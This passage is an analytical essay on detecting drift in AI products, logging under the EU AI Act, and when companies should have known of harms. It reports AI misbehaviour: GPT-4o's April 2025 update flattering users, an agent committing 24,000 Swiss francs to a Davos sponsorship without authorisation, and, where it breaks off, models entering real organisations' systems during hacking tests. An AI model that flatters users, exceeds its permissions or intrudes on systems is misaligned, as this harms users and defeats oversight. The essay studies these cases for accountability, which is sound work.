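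The employer could check more cheaply by keeping 200 old applications and resubmitting them every week. If a new model decides 2 per cent of applications differently, the chance that at least one of the 200 gets a different decision is 98 per cent. The employer would know within a week that something had changed, but not whether the new decisions were worse. This works well only if the tool gives the same answer each time the same application is submitted, and language models often don't.

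### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In an early demonstration that companies' public models change over time, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84.0 per cent of the time, and the June version 51.1 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the results do not show a model changing under a fixed version name.

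The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the experiment measured behaviour, not capability. A model can keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the paper had tested 500 numbers, all prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They argued that both versions were guessing and differed only in their usual guess.

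Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and the figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from that expanded test. But they drew them from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5, whereas the critics had left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably handle the easy numbers and not the hard ones, which would explain why it did well on one test and very badly on the other. The June version did get worse at reasoning step by step when told to, though. It largely ignored the instruction, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

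The critics have the stronger argument about programming. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed their tests, against 52 per cent in March. But a company whose software ran the programs automatically would have seen nine in ten of them fail, and the critics also warn that changed behaviour can break a product. A company with a duty to monitor should therefore test the whole system as its staff use it, including the formatting.

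Monitoring should also track changes in individual answers, not just the average score. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent between versions, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed because the newer version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### Testing a model from the outside

Customers who rent a model often receive no version identifier with its answers, so researchers have looked for ways to detect a change from the answers alone. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with deliberate randomness switched off.

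Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers instead. One pile comes from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date, and the other from the service today. Their measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word). They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average k within pile 1) + (average k within pile 2) − 2 × (average k between the piles)

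If one model wrote both piles, answers from different piles resemble each other as much as answers from the same pile, and the MMD is close to zero. A tester can estimate how far the MMD might stray from zero by chance by shuffling the answers between the piles many times and recomputing it each time. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to AI agents, comparing which tools they choose instead of what they write. For customers who have their own copy of the model, *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but about 100 from the copy.

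Gao and colleagues tried their test on 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. These all offered Meta's Llama models, so the reference was Meta's published weights. Some endpoints differed from the reference as much as a different model would. However, the size of the difference, measured by MMD, only moderately predicted a difference in accuracy on programming problems, so an alarm from this test shows that the answers have changed but doesn't show that they are worse.

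Small changes are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that the same test detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. Standard exams barely helped either, since one large Llama model scored 78.2 per cent on a general-knowledge test before quantization and 77.8 per cent after. The researchers concluded that no software test works reliably for every service against a provider determined to hide a substitution.

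They got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which some services return along with each answer. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might write, and these numbers shift even when the chosen word stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter "x", ask for one token back, and average each token's log probability over many requests. Their statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

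S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

where āᵢ is the average for token i and m is the number of tokens. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

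The test uses five prompts and sends each one three times. If the two possible tokens are equally likely, all three requests will return the same token by luck a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

Both studies measure accuracy as the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

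| Test | Requests per check | Accuracy in experiments | Findings in live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | caught 77% of altered models (median), at a 5% false-alarm rate | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights, at the 1% level |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 10 in experiments, 24 live | 0.92 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
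| Chauvin and colleagues, tied prompts | 15 | 0.90 | 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days |

It is hard to know how many of the changes in live services were real. A public changelog confirms one of the eight lasting changes: in January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected one Mistral model to a quite different one. The 37 suspected changes have no such confirmation. The researchers asked four providers about earlier changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

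The log-probability test compares one day of hourly requests with the day before, so it can detect a change within about a day. The tied-prompt study waited four days to confirm that a change would last, and estimated that hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. A supplier that builds its product on a rented model would struggle to argue that this was too expensive. An alarm would give the supplier reason to know that something had changed, and a review of actual rejections could then show whether applicants were suffering. An auditor who tests only twice, a year apart, as Facchini did with the venture capital prompts, can tell that a change happened but not in which month.

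### False alarms and who answers them

Each extra measure gives a company another chance to catch a problem but also adds false alarms. Suppose the employer tracks 40 independent measures and tests each one daily at a 1 per cent error rate. Even if nothing changes, it can expect 40 × 365 × 0.01 = 146 false alarms a year, with at least one on about a third of days. In practice many measures move together, so the alarms would come in bunches, but the yearly average would be the same.

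If two real drifts occur in a year and the system catches both, only about one alarm in 74 is genuine. A manager who has looked into 60 alarms and found nothing will be tempted to skip the next one. Skipping it would be careless but not wilful blindness, because the manager has good reason to think any particular alarm is false.

The employer can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. Dividing the 1 per cent error rate by 40 brings them down to about four a year, but detecting the rise from 2 to 4 per cent then takes about 2,940 reviewed cases, or 59 days at 50 a day instead of 23. Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict threshold for their live monitoring, reporting a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A company could instead keep a sensitive threshold for the few measures closest to serious harm and a strict one for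 everything else.

Nirujan and colleagues note that a drift test often detects a change in a distribution without identifying the cause. They also note that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, the tendency of people who receive too many alerts to stop responding. One approach in their review maps how the parts of a system affect each other and traces an alert back to its likely source. The employer could then see whether a faulty data feed or a new kind of applicant set it off.

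There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in daily use. Naveed and colleagues counted 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. The detection times above are therefore better estimates of what a careful company could achieve than of what companies actually achieve.

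It is often unclear who has to act on an alarm. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies acknowledge the need for human review but few give a concrete way to assign responsibility for it. Naveed and colleagues write that monitoring depends on clearly assigned responsibilities and procedures for passing problems up to someone who can fix them. In the employer's case, the data team might assume that recruiters read the alarms, while the recruiters assume that the supplier does. A written plan can prevent this by naming the person who must investigate and setting a deadline.

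## What logs make knowable

Whoever investigates an alarm will start with the system's logs, the stored records of what it received, did and produced. Suppose the employer's weekly test of old applications sets off an alarm on 8 March. If the logs include the model's version for each rejection, the investigator can sort the rejections by version and find within minutes that the problem began on 1 March, when the supplier replaced the model. If they contain only names and the word "rejected", she may never find the cause.

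### What a useful log contains

To reconstruct drift or misuse, an investigator needs roughly the following about each decision:

| Entry | Example from the screening tool | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32 on 3 March | Finding when a change began |
| Version | The model's release number | Separating the old model's decisions from the new one's |
| Configuration | System prompt, cut-off score | Finding changes in the software around the model |
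| Input | The application, and the account that submitted it | Rerunning the case, or finding out who misused the tool |
| Output | A score of 41, rejected | Measuring error rates |
| Tool calls | A search of a professional register | Tracing a fault to an outside program |
| Human overrides | A recruiter reinstates the applicant | Counting how often staff disagree with the tool |
| Alerts | Rejection rate above its threshold | Establishing when somebody could have noticed |

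*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software that finds gaps in a company's compliance with the AI Act, has a similar list. It treats a missing version as a separate fault, because without the version nobody can reproduce the decision. The version is often the hardest entry to obtain for a rented model. The employer can still log the product name, the date and the results of its own weekly test, which would narrow the timing of a change to one week.

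Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose adding people's decisions to the same record. Their audit trail lists events in time order, from the choice of a model through training, testing and release to daily use. When a manager approves an update or waives a safety check, the trail records who did it, why, and for which model. A recorded waiver could also be strong evidence of actual knowledge, since the manager had to name the check the company was skipping.

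In one example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank then has to work out which version was answering customers that day, what instructions it had, and who had approved them. In many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, test records and emails. An audit trail would put it in one sequence. The bank would still have to interview its staff, because the order of events doesn't prove what caused the bad advice.

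An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain for this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The hash of each entry n depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits a March entry in July, the March hash no longer matches, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash too, so stronger versions add digital signatures or send the hashes to an outside timestamping service. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

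### What practitioners log in fact

Existing logs often fall well short of this. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They chose projects whose code or discussions showed some concern for fairness, privacy, transparency or safety. From these they sampled 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write something to a log:

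| What the statement recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

They also asked practitioners whether their logging supported responsible AI. Only 12 replied, and one said, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

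These figures probably understate what a careful bank or hospital records. Much of the code on GitHub trains models and never serves customers, and a single logging statement can write a million entries. A timestamped debugging message can also help an investigator. Still, a company that keeps whatever its programmers happened to log is unlikely to have the records it needs to measure drift.

### What the AI Act will require

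Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to RGPD's *Article 12*, a copy of the legal text, the logs must capture events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- the provider's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

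Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. The screening tool's supplier might therefore hold the record of model versions while the employer holds the record of overrides, and an investigator would need both. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the logging rules will not apply to the screening tool before December 2027.

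Six months of logs would have been just enough in the employer's case. The complaint arrived at the start of July, so the logs would have reached back to January and included two months of the old model's decisions. If the complaint had arrived in September, an employer that kept only the six-month minimum would have deleted all of the old model's logs, and nobody could have compared the two models.

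The aai-institute points out that the Act also gives no specific guidance on what to record, so the fields that *ComplianceAtlas* calls mandatory are an interpretation. A European standard may settle the matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that a draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the Act points towards a need to prove which model version was running but does not define how. A company could log the time and result of every rejection, leave out the version, and argue that it had complied. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general point that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still not help the people who are supposed to oversee the system.

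Under Article 21(2), a national authority that gives reasons can obtain the logs a provider controls. An injured person would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's rules on disclosing evidence in product liability cases.

### Does a company know what is in its logs?

Suppose the employer's log contained clear evidence of the drift by the end of March, but nobody opened it until July. Until then, the company had the evidence without anyone there knowing about the drift.

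American law traditionally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. In most courts, a prosecutor who charges a company with a crime that requires knowledge must find one employee who knew everything relevant. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) argues that this rewards companies for keeping information scattered, whether or not they do it on purpose.

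Some courts have responded with the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds together what different employees know. In the leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), tellers had separately cashed cheques totalling more than $10,000 for the same customer, and the bank had not reported the transactions as the law required. Another employee knew about the reporting rule but not about the cheques. The employees were all acquitted because none of them knew both things, but an appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

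Diamantis shows that the court credited the bank not only with the facts its employees knew, but also with the conclusion that followed from them. In his simplified version, one teller knows about a withdrawal of $5,500, a second knows about another $5,500, and a third employee knows the $10,000 limit. Pooling their knowledge gives the bank three facts, but somebody still has to add the withdrawals and compare the total with the limit. If a company knows everything that follows from what its employees know, it knows far more than anyone could ever work out. Most federal appeals courts have been unfriendly to the doctrine, and critics say it punishes carelessness as though it were knowledge.

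Under his own proposal, the functional account, a company counts as knowing a conclusion if it is close enough to what its employees already know. He measures closeness by effort and obviousness. Effort is how much it would have taken to set up a system that put some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the share of similar companies whose systems would have drawn it. Suppose one of the employer's recruiters knows that she has reinstated 30 good applicants since March, and an engineer knows that the model changed on 1 March. The effort is small, because one email would connect the two facts. If most large employers already compare overrides before and after an update, the conclusion is also obvious, and the company would count as knowing that the new model was worse.

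Diamantis sets a high standard because he is writing about crimes. A large majority of similar companies, not just an average one, must be able to reach the conclusion with relatively little effort. A company that does not meet this standard could still lose a negligence case on the ground that it should have known.

His account deals well with the recruiter and the engineer, but it has a gap for logs because it starts from what employees know. If the only evidence is in a database that no employee has opened, no employee knows the facts needed to draw the conclusion.

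### Perrier's formula

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, counts a company's databases and logs as part of its memory. The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. On this view, what a company should have known depends on how quickly and reliably it could have looked the information up.

Perrier gives each search procedure a score between 0 and 1:

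score = 1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

T is the time the search takes, and τ is a reference time that suits the context. A search that takes exactly τ loses half its score. The total error, ε, combines three possible failures:

ε = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

In a retrieval error, the search misses the right record or finds a wrong one. In a generation error, a language model misstates the record's contents, and in a verification error, the final check goes wrong. The company should have known a fact if its best available procedure scores at or above a threshold.

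Suppose the employer wants to know whether wrongful rejections have risen since the update. Let τ be 7 days, and let the error rates be 10 per cent for retrieval, zero for generation and 5 per cent for verification. The combined accuracy is 0.90 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the total error is 0.145.

| Procedure | Time | Speed factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review of paper files | 30 days | 1/(1 + 30/7) = 0.19 | 0.16 |
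| Database search | 0.1 days | 1/(1 + 0.1/7) = 0.99 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the company with the searchable database should have known. This fits the intuition that a company has less excuse for ignorance when it could have found the answer with a two-hour query.

However, the result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. With a threshold of 0.5, a search as accurate as this one counts only if it takes less than five days. With a threshold of 0.7, which Perrier uses in simulations, the limit drops to about a day and a half. If τ were 45 days, even the manual review would score 0.51 and pass at the lower threshold. In one of the simulations, a company that found the right documents in six seconds scored 0.63 and one that took two seconds scored 0.83, so only the faster one passed. No court would care about those four seconds, which mattered only because the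 reference time, judging by the scores, was about ten seconds.

Perrier accepts that the threshold must reflect the stakes and the legal standard. Choosing it is therefore a value judgement, which Perrier's formula can make explicit but can't make for a court. Unlike Judge Hand's formula, Perrier's score leaves out the size of the harm, so the court would have to set a lower threshold for a hospital than for a music service.

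The formula for total error also assumes that the steps fail independently. They may not if, for example, the same language model both finds and checks a document and misreads the same euphemism each time. This makes little difference when the errors are small. In the example above, the chance that both steps succeed is between 85 and 90 per cent however the errors are related. But if each step fails 40 per cent of the time, the chance could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, and the company could be above or below the threshold. When the steps are related, Perrier recommends measuring the combined error directly or using a suitable bound.

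I think the hardest problem is that someone first has to ask the question.

A log of a million decisions contains answers to a vast number of questions, such as whether rejections rose for applicants with career gaps, or for those who applied on a Sunday. A quick search for any one answer might score 0.84, so the formula would imply that the company should have known them all. The collective knowledge doctrine has the same problem. Perrier limits the formula to legally relevant facts, but there are still many of those.

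Older legal ideas help narrow down what a company should check. Once three recruiters have complained about strange shortlists, the company has reason to ask whether the tool has changed. Even without complaints, it should ask the questions that most similar companies ask, which is Diamantis's test of obviousness. The company would then have a good excuse for never checking for Sunday applicants, but not for never checking the tool's error rate after an update.

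### The incentive not to log or look

A company that keeps no log has a retrieval error of 100 per cent and a score of zero, so under Perrier's formula it has no constructive knowledge. Diamantis's measure of effort has a similar weakness, because any conclusion takes more effort to reach from poor records.

The problem appears in Perrier's main simulation, which compares two imaginary companies searching the same 62 invented documents. The old-fashioned company searches by keyword and scores zero because the documents about hiring bias use indirect language. The modern company searches by meaning and scores 0.83. Perrier concludes that the old-fashioned company should have known about the bias. That seems right, but the formula uses only the procedures available to the company, and those scored zero. The conclusion comes from comparing the company with a better-equipped one. Courts would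 have to make the same comparison and ask what a careful company would have found in its records.

Companies also have reasons not to look. Diamantis points out that an internal audit can help prevent crimes but can also create the knowledge that turns innocent conduct into a crime. Middle managers learn which things their superiors would rather not hear. The incentive not to look is weaker where liability depends on what a company should have known, since ignorance is then a poor defence. It doesn't disappear, because the injured person still has to prove the case, and logs are often the best evidence.

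Mandatory logging is one answer. Once Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply, the provider of a high-risk system won't be able to choose a design that records nothing. But the rules can't ensure that anyone reads the logs, and they don't cover systems that are not high-risk.

Courts can also hold missing records against the company that should have kept them. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that missing or selectively designed logs should count as evidence of a defective design. A court could then presume that the records would have been unfavorable to whoever controlled the logging, or place the burden of proof on that party. Similarly, in the Kmart decision, the store could not defeat the claim by having no record of its inspections.

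American federal courts are more cautious when a party loses electronic data that it should have kept for a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they may presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. This caution is reasonable because a disk can fail and a company may delete old records to comply with privacy law. But the rule does little about a company that never recorded anything, which Yao's proposal would cover.

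Reluctance to look can also become wilful blindness. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit. The ease of the search would by itself show only that the firm should have known, but the warning and the manager's instruction suggest that it was avoiding the answer.

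### Must a company read everything?

If companies had constructive knowledge of everything in their logs, the safest course would be to read all of it. For a chatbot, that would mean employees or software going through customers' private conversations about illness, debt and divorce. The screening tool's logs contain people's work histories and home addresses, and its record of overrides could be used to spy on recruiters.

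European data protection law also limits logging, because it requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore includes deletion policies in what an assessor should check. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favouring details such as time and version over the text itself, removing sensitive passages, and logging who looks at the logs. They suggest that the audit trail hold hashes and short summaries, with pointers to fuller records kept under stricter access controls.

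This protects people but limits what the company can find out. A hash can confirm that an application produced in court is the one the tool processed, but a recruiter can't use it to judge whether the applicant was good.

The employer needs to read much less than the objection suggests. To detect a rise in wrongful rejections from 2 to 4 per cent, recruiters would have to review about 2,280 cases in all. If the tool rejects 500 people a day, six months of logs contain about 91,000 rejections, so the recruiters would read about 2.5 per cent of them. The employer can store the rest under restricted access and open a file only when that applicant complains. It can also count rejections by week and version without anyone reading an application.

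Misuse is harder to find this way, because the evidence is often in the text of conversations and a random sample will usually miss one abuser among thousands of users. A company could reasonably wait for a complaint or an automated alert before reading a particular person's conversations. Constructive knowledge should therefore cover what a proportionate review would have revealed, not everything the company could technically have read.

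### Reading a shared plan from an agent's log

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use outside tools, produce a different kind of record. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which the man had not asked for.

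Yao proposes that courts use an agent's log to find where the agent departed from the plan the user authorised. The log would include the user's instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, its intermediate steps and any approvals. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of what it takes for people to act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it jointly and makes plans that depend on the other's part. Each adjusts to what the other does and continues as long as the other does, and both know all this.

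Yao doesn't claim that AI agents have intentions of this kind. The argument is that they behave enough like partners for people to trust them with a task and stop checking. For any harmful step, a court would ask four questions that the log can help to answer:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the agent had?
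4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making a large payment, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the user asked the agent to get meetings, and sponsorship was one possible way to do so. The agent committed to a five-figure payment without the user's confirmation, though its permissions would still need checking. Yao concludes that a request for meetings does not authorise a payment of that size, so a developer or deployer that set no spending cap may be liable. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts could share the blame.

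Yao calls a case autonomous drift when no chain connects the user's goal to the harm. The example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though the user never asked it to. This is narrower than the usual sense of drift, since it happens within one user's conversations and the model itself may not have changed.

The method works only if the log accurately records what happened. An agent generates its stated subgoals as text, and Perrier notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to a model's decisions. Payments and sent messages are firmer evidence. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole decision. The AI Act offers little help here because its documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems do not contain the word "agent", according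 to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

Yao's questions are about a single incident, but a developer could ask the fourth one about all its logs at once. Suppose unconfirmed payments rise from 2 to 20 per 10,000 tasks after an update. A developer that records payments and approvals could find the increase with a query that takes minutes, and would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

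## What developers should notice

A developer can usually run a query like that before anyone else can, because it makes most of the changes and sees every customer's traffic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The employer who reviewed 50 rejections a day would have needed 13,800 cases, or 276 days, to detect a rise in errors from 2 to 2.5 per cent. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand rated one answer a week, OpenAI could gather that many cases in about five hours.

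That data helps only if the developer measures the right thing. In three incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, a popular product got worse and the developer's tests did not show it. The evidence comes mostly from the developers' own accounts, which may be biased in their favor.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

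- **Before launch:** The standard tests looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off.
- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update to everyone.
- **27 April:** After two days of watching usage and feedback, the company saw that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night.
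- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **2 May:** It published a detailed explanation, having given a shorter one earlier that week.

OpenAI made its first repair three days after release, which is quick. It is harder to say what the company should have known before 24 April. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But none of the tests it ran before releasing a new version measured sycophancy.

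The A/B test could not fill that gap. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and it uses the same kind of ratings to judge the results of its A/B tests. A model that has learned to please users will therefore do well on those tests.

In OpenAI's defence, the testers were worried about tone and style, and none of them mentioned sycophancy. It would help to know how often testers have vague doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless, because if they have doubts about every release, one more is weak evidence. But OpenAI already had reason to look for sycophancy, and it began adding a test for it soon after the rollback. In the *Borel* asbestos case, Judge Wisdom required manufacturers to test in proportion to the danger. By that standard, a court could fairly date OpenAI's constructive knowledge to the launch.

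OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". A plaintiff could not use the new sycophancy test to prove negligence, because Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars using later improvements for that purpose. It is less clear that the rule also bars using OpenAI's admission.

The company also made the problem harder for others to notice. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes included little about what had changed.

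### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models were complaining while the company's tests showed nothing wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. Anthropic had fixed the bugs and published its account by 17 September.

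This was version drift. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each type of chip needs its own adjustments, and at least one of the bugs was specific to Google's chips.

Anthropic gave two reasons for missing the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result may not detect it. The company's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback.

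Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent of test questions right, and a bug ruins one answer in a hundred. Its score would fall to 79.2 per cent, a drop that a test of 500 questions would almost never reveal. To detect it reliably, Anthropic would need about 40,000 questions before the change and another 40,000 after it, by the formula used earlier for wrongful rejections.

But a developer has better measures than exam scores. Anthropic can see its model's log probabilities, so it could have sent identical prompts to all three kinds of chip every hour and compared the numbers. Chauvin and colleagues did something similar from outside. The check would have taken few resources but been imperfect, because the chips differ slightly even when nothing is wrong and an intermittent bug might not have affected the test prompts.

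The privacy explanation is reasonable up to a point, but Anthropic's engineers had more freedom to read the conversations users sent as feedback, and they could have counted complaints by chip type without reading any conversations.

When Anthropic should have known depends on how the complaints accumulated. A few days should have been enough if they clustered on one kind of chip, but the end of August might be a fairer date if they were thinly scattered across all three.

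### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The third incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
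| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long reasoning could make the screen appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly weaker results at the lower setting, so it had actual knowledge of the trade-off from 4 March. It explained the change in a message inside the product but misjudged how much users would mind, and they soon began to complain.

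The bug of 26 March is a better example of constructive knowledge. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

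The obvious test would have been to leave a session idle for an hour and then keep working in it. That test might still not have revealed the bug, because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version.

The server records probably held a better clue. Claude Code saves money by keeping recently processed text in a cache, and the bug kept forcing the servers to process text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits too fast, and it says it manages its cache carefully. The number of cache failures in resumed sessions should have risen from 26 March, and an engineer could have seen the rise without opening a conversation. Whether the rise would have stood out depends on how many sessions sat idle for an hour.

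On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If the score fell from 80 to 77 per cent, a test of 500 questions would detect it only about one time in five, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 questions for each version. Still, Anthropic could have run the broader tests before the release, as it now promises to do for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

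Outsiders could find signs of the decline in their own logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to starting with code edits, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

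### Did the complaints look like normal variation?

Anthropic began investigating in early March. It says that at first the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. This is plausible, since people often say a model has got worse when it has not, and each change affected different users at different times.

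Random variation is probably not the explanation, though. Suppose that 2 per cent of sessions normally produce a complaint and that the tool handles 100,000 sessions a day. The daily rate would then typically vary by about 0.04 percentage points by chance. A rise to 2.2 per cent is a change of 0.2 points, more than four times that variation, so the company could see it within a day.

Other kinds of variation do not shrink as the data grow. New users arrive, people attempt harder tasks, and one popular post can prompt a thousand complaints. A developer can account for these by keeping a control group, say one user in a hundred, on the old version. A popular post would affect both groups, but a bad update would affect only the users who received it. With 1,000 sessions a day in the control group, the developer could detect a rise in complaints from 2 to 2.5 per cent in about a week. Neither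 the employer nor its recruiters could run this experiment on a rented model, because only the developer can keep the old version running.

Anthropic also had more reason to believe its users in March 2026 than it had the previous summer, because it had already learned that its tests could look normal while the complaints were right. Yet InfoQ reports that some users felt its initial response implied nothing was wrong.

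"Normal variation" therefore excuses a delay of perhaps a week or two. This excuse is weakest for the change of 4 March, since users were complaining about the loss that Anthropic's tests had predicted. For the caching bug, early April seems a fair date for constructive knowledge. By then complaints had continued for a month, and Anthropic could compare a week of records from before and after the release. Anthropic found the fault in the instruction to write less within four days, and a court would have little reason to demand more unless it thought Anthropic should have run the broader tests first.

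### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The companies have published unusually exact dates showing what was in their records and when somebody acted on it, although these were not cases of drift in a product.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe a series of warnings before its models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models:

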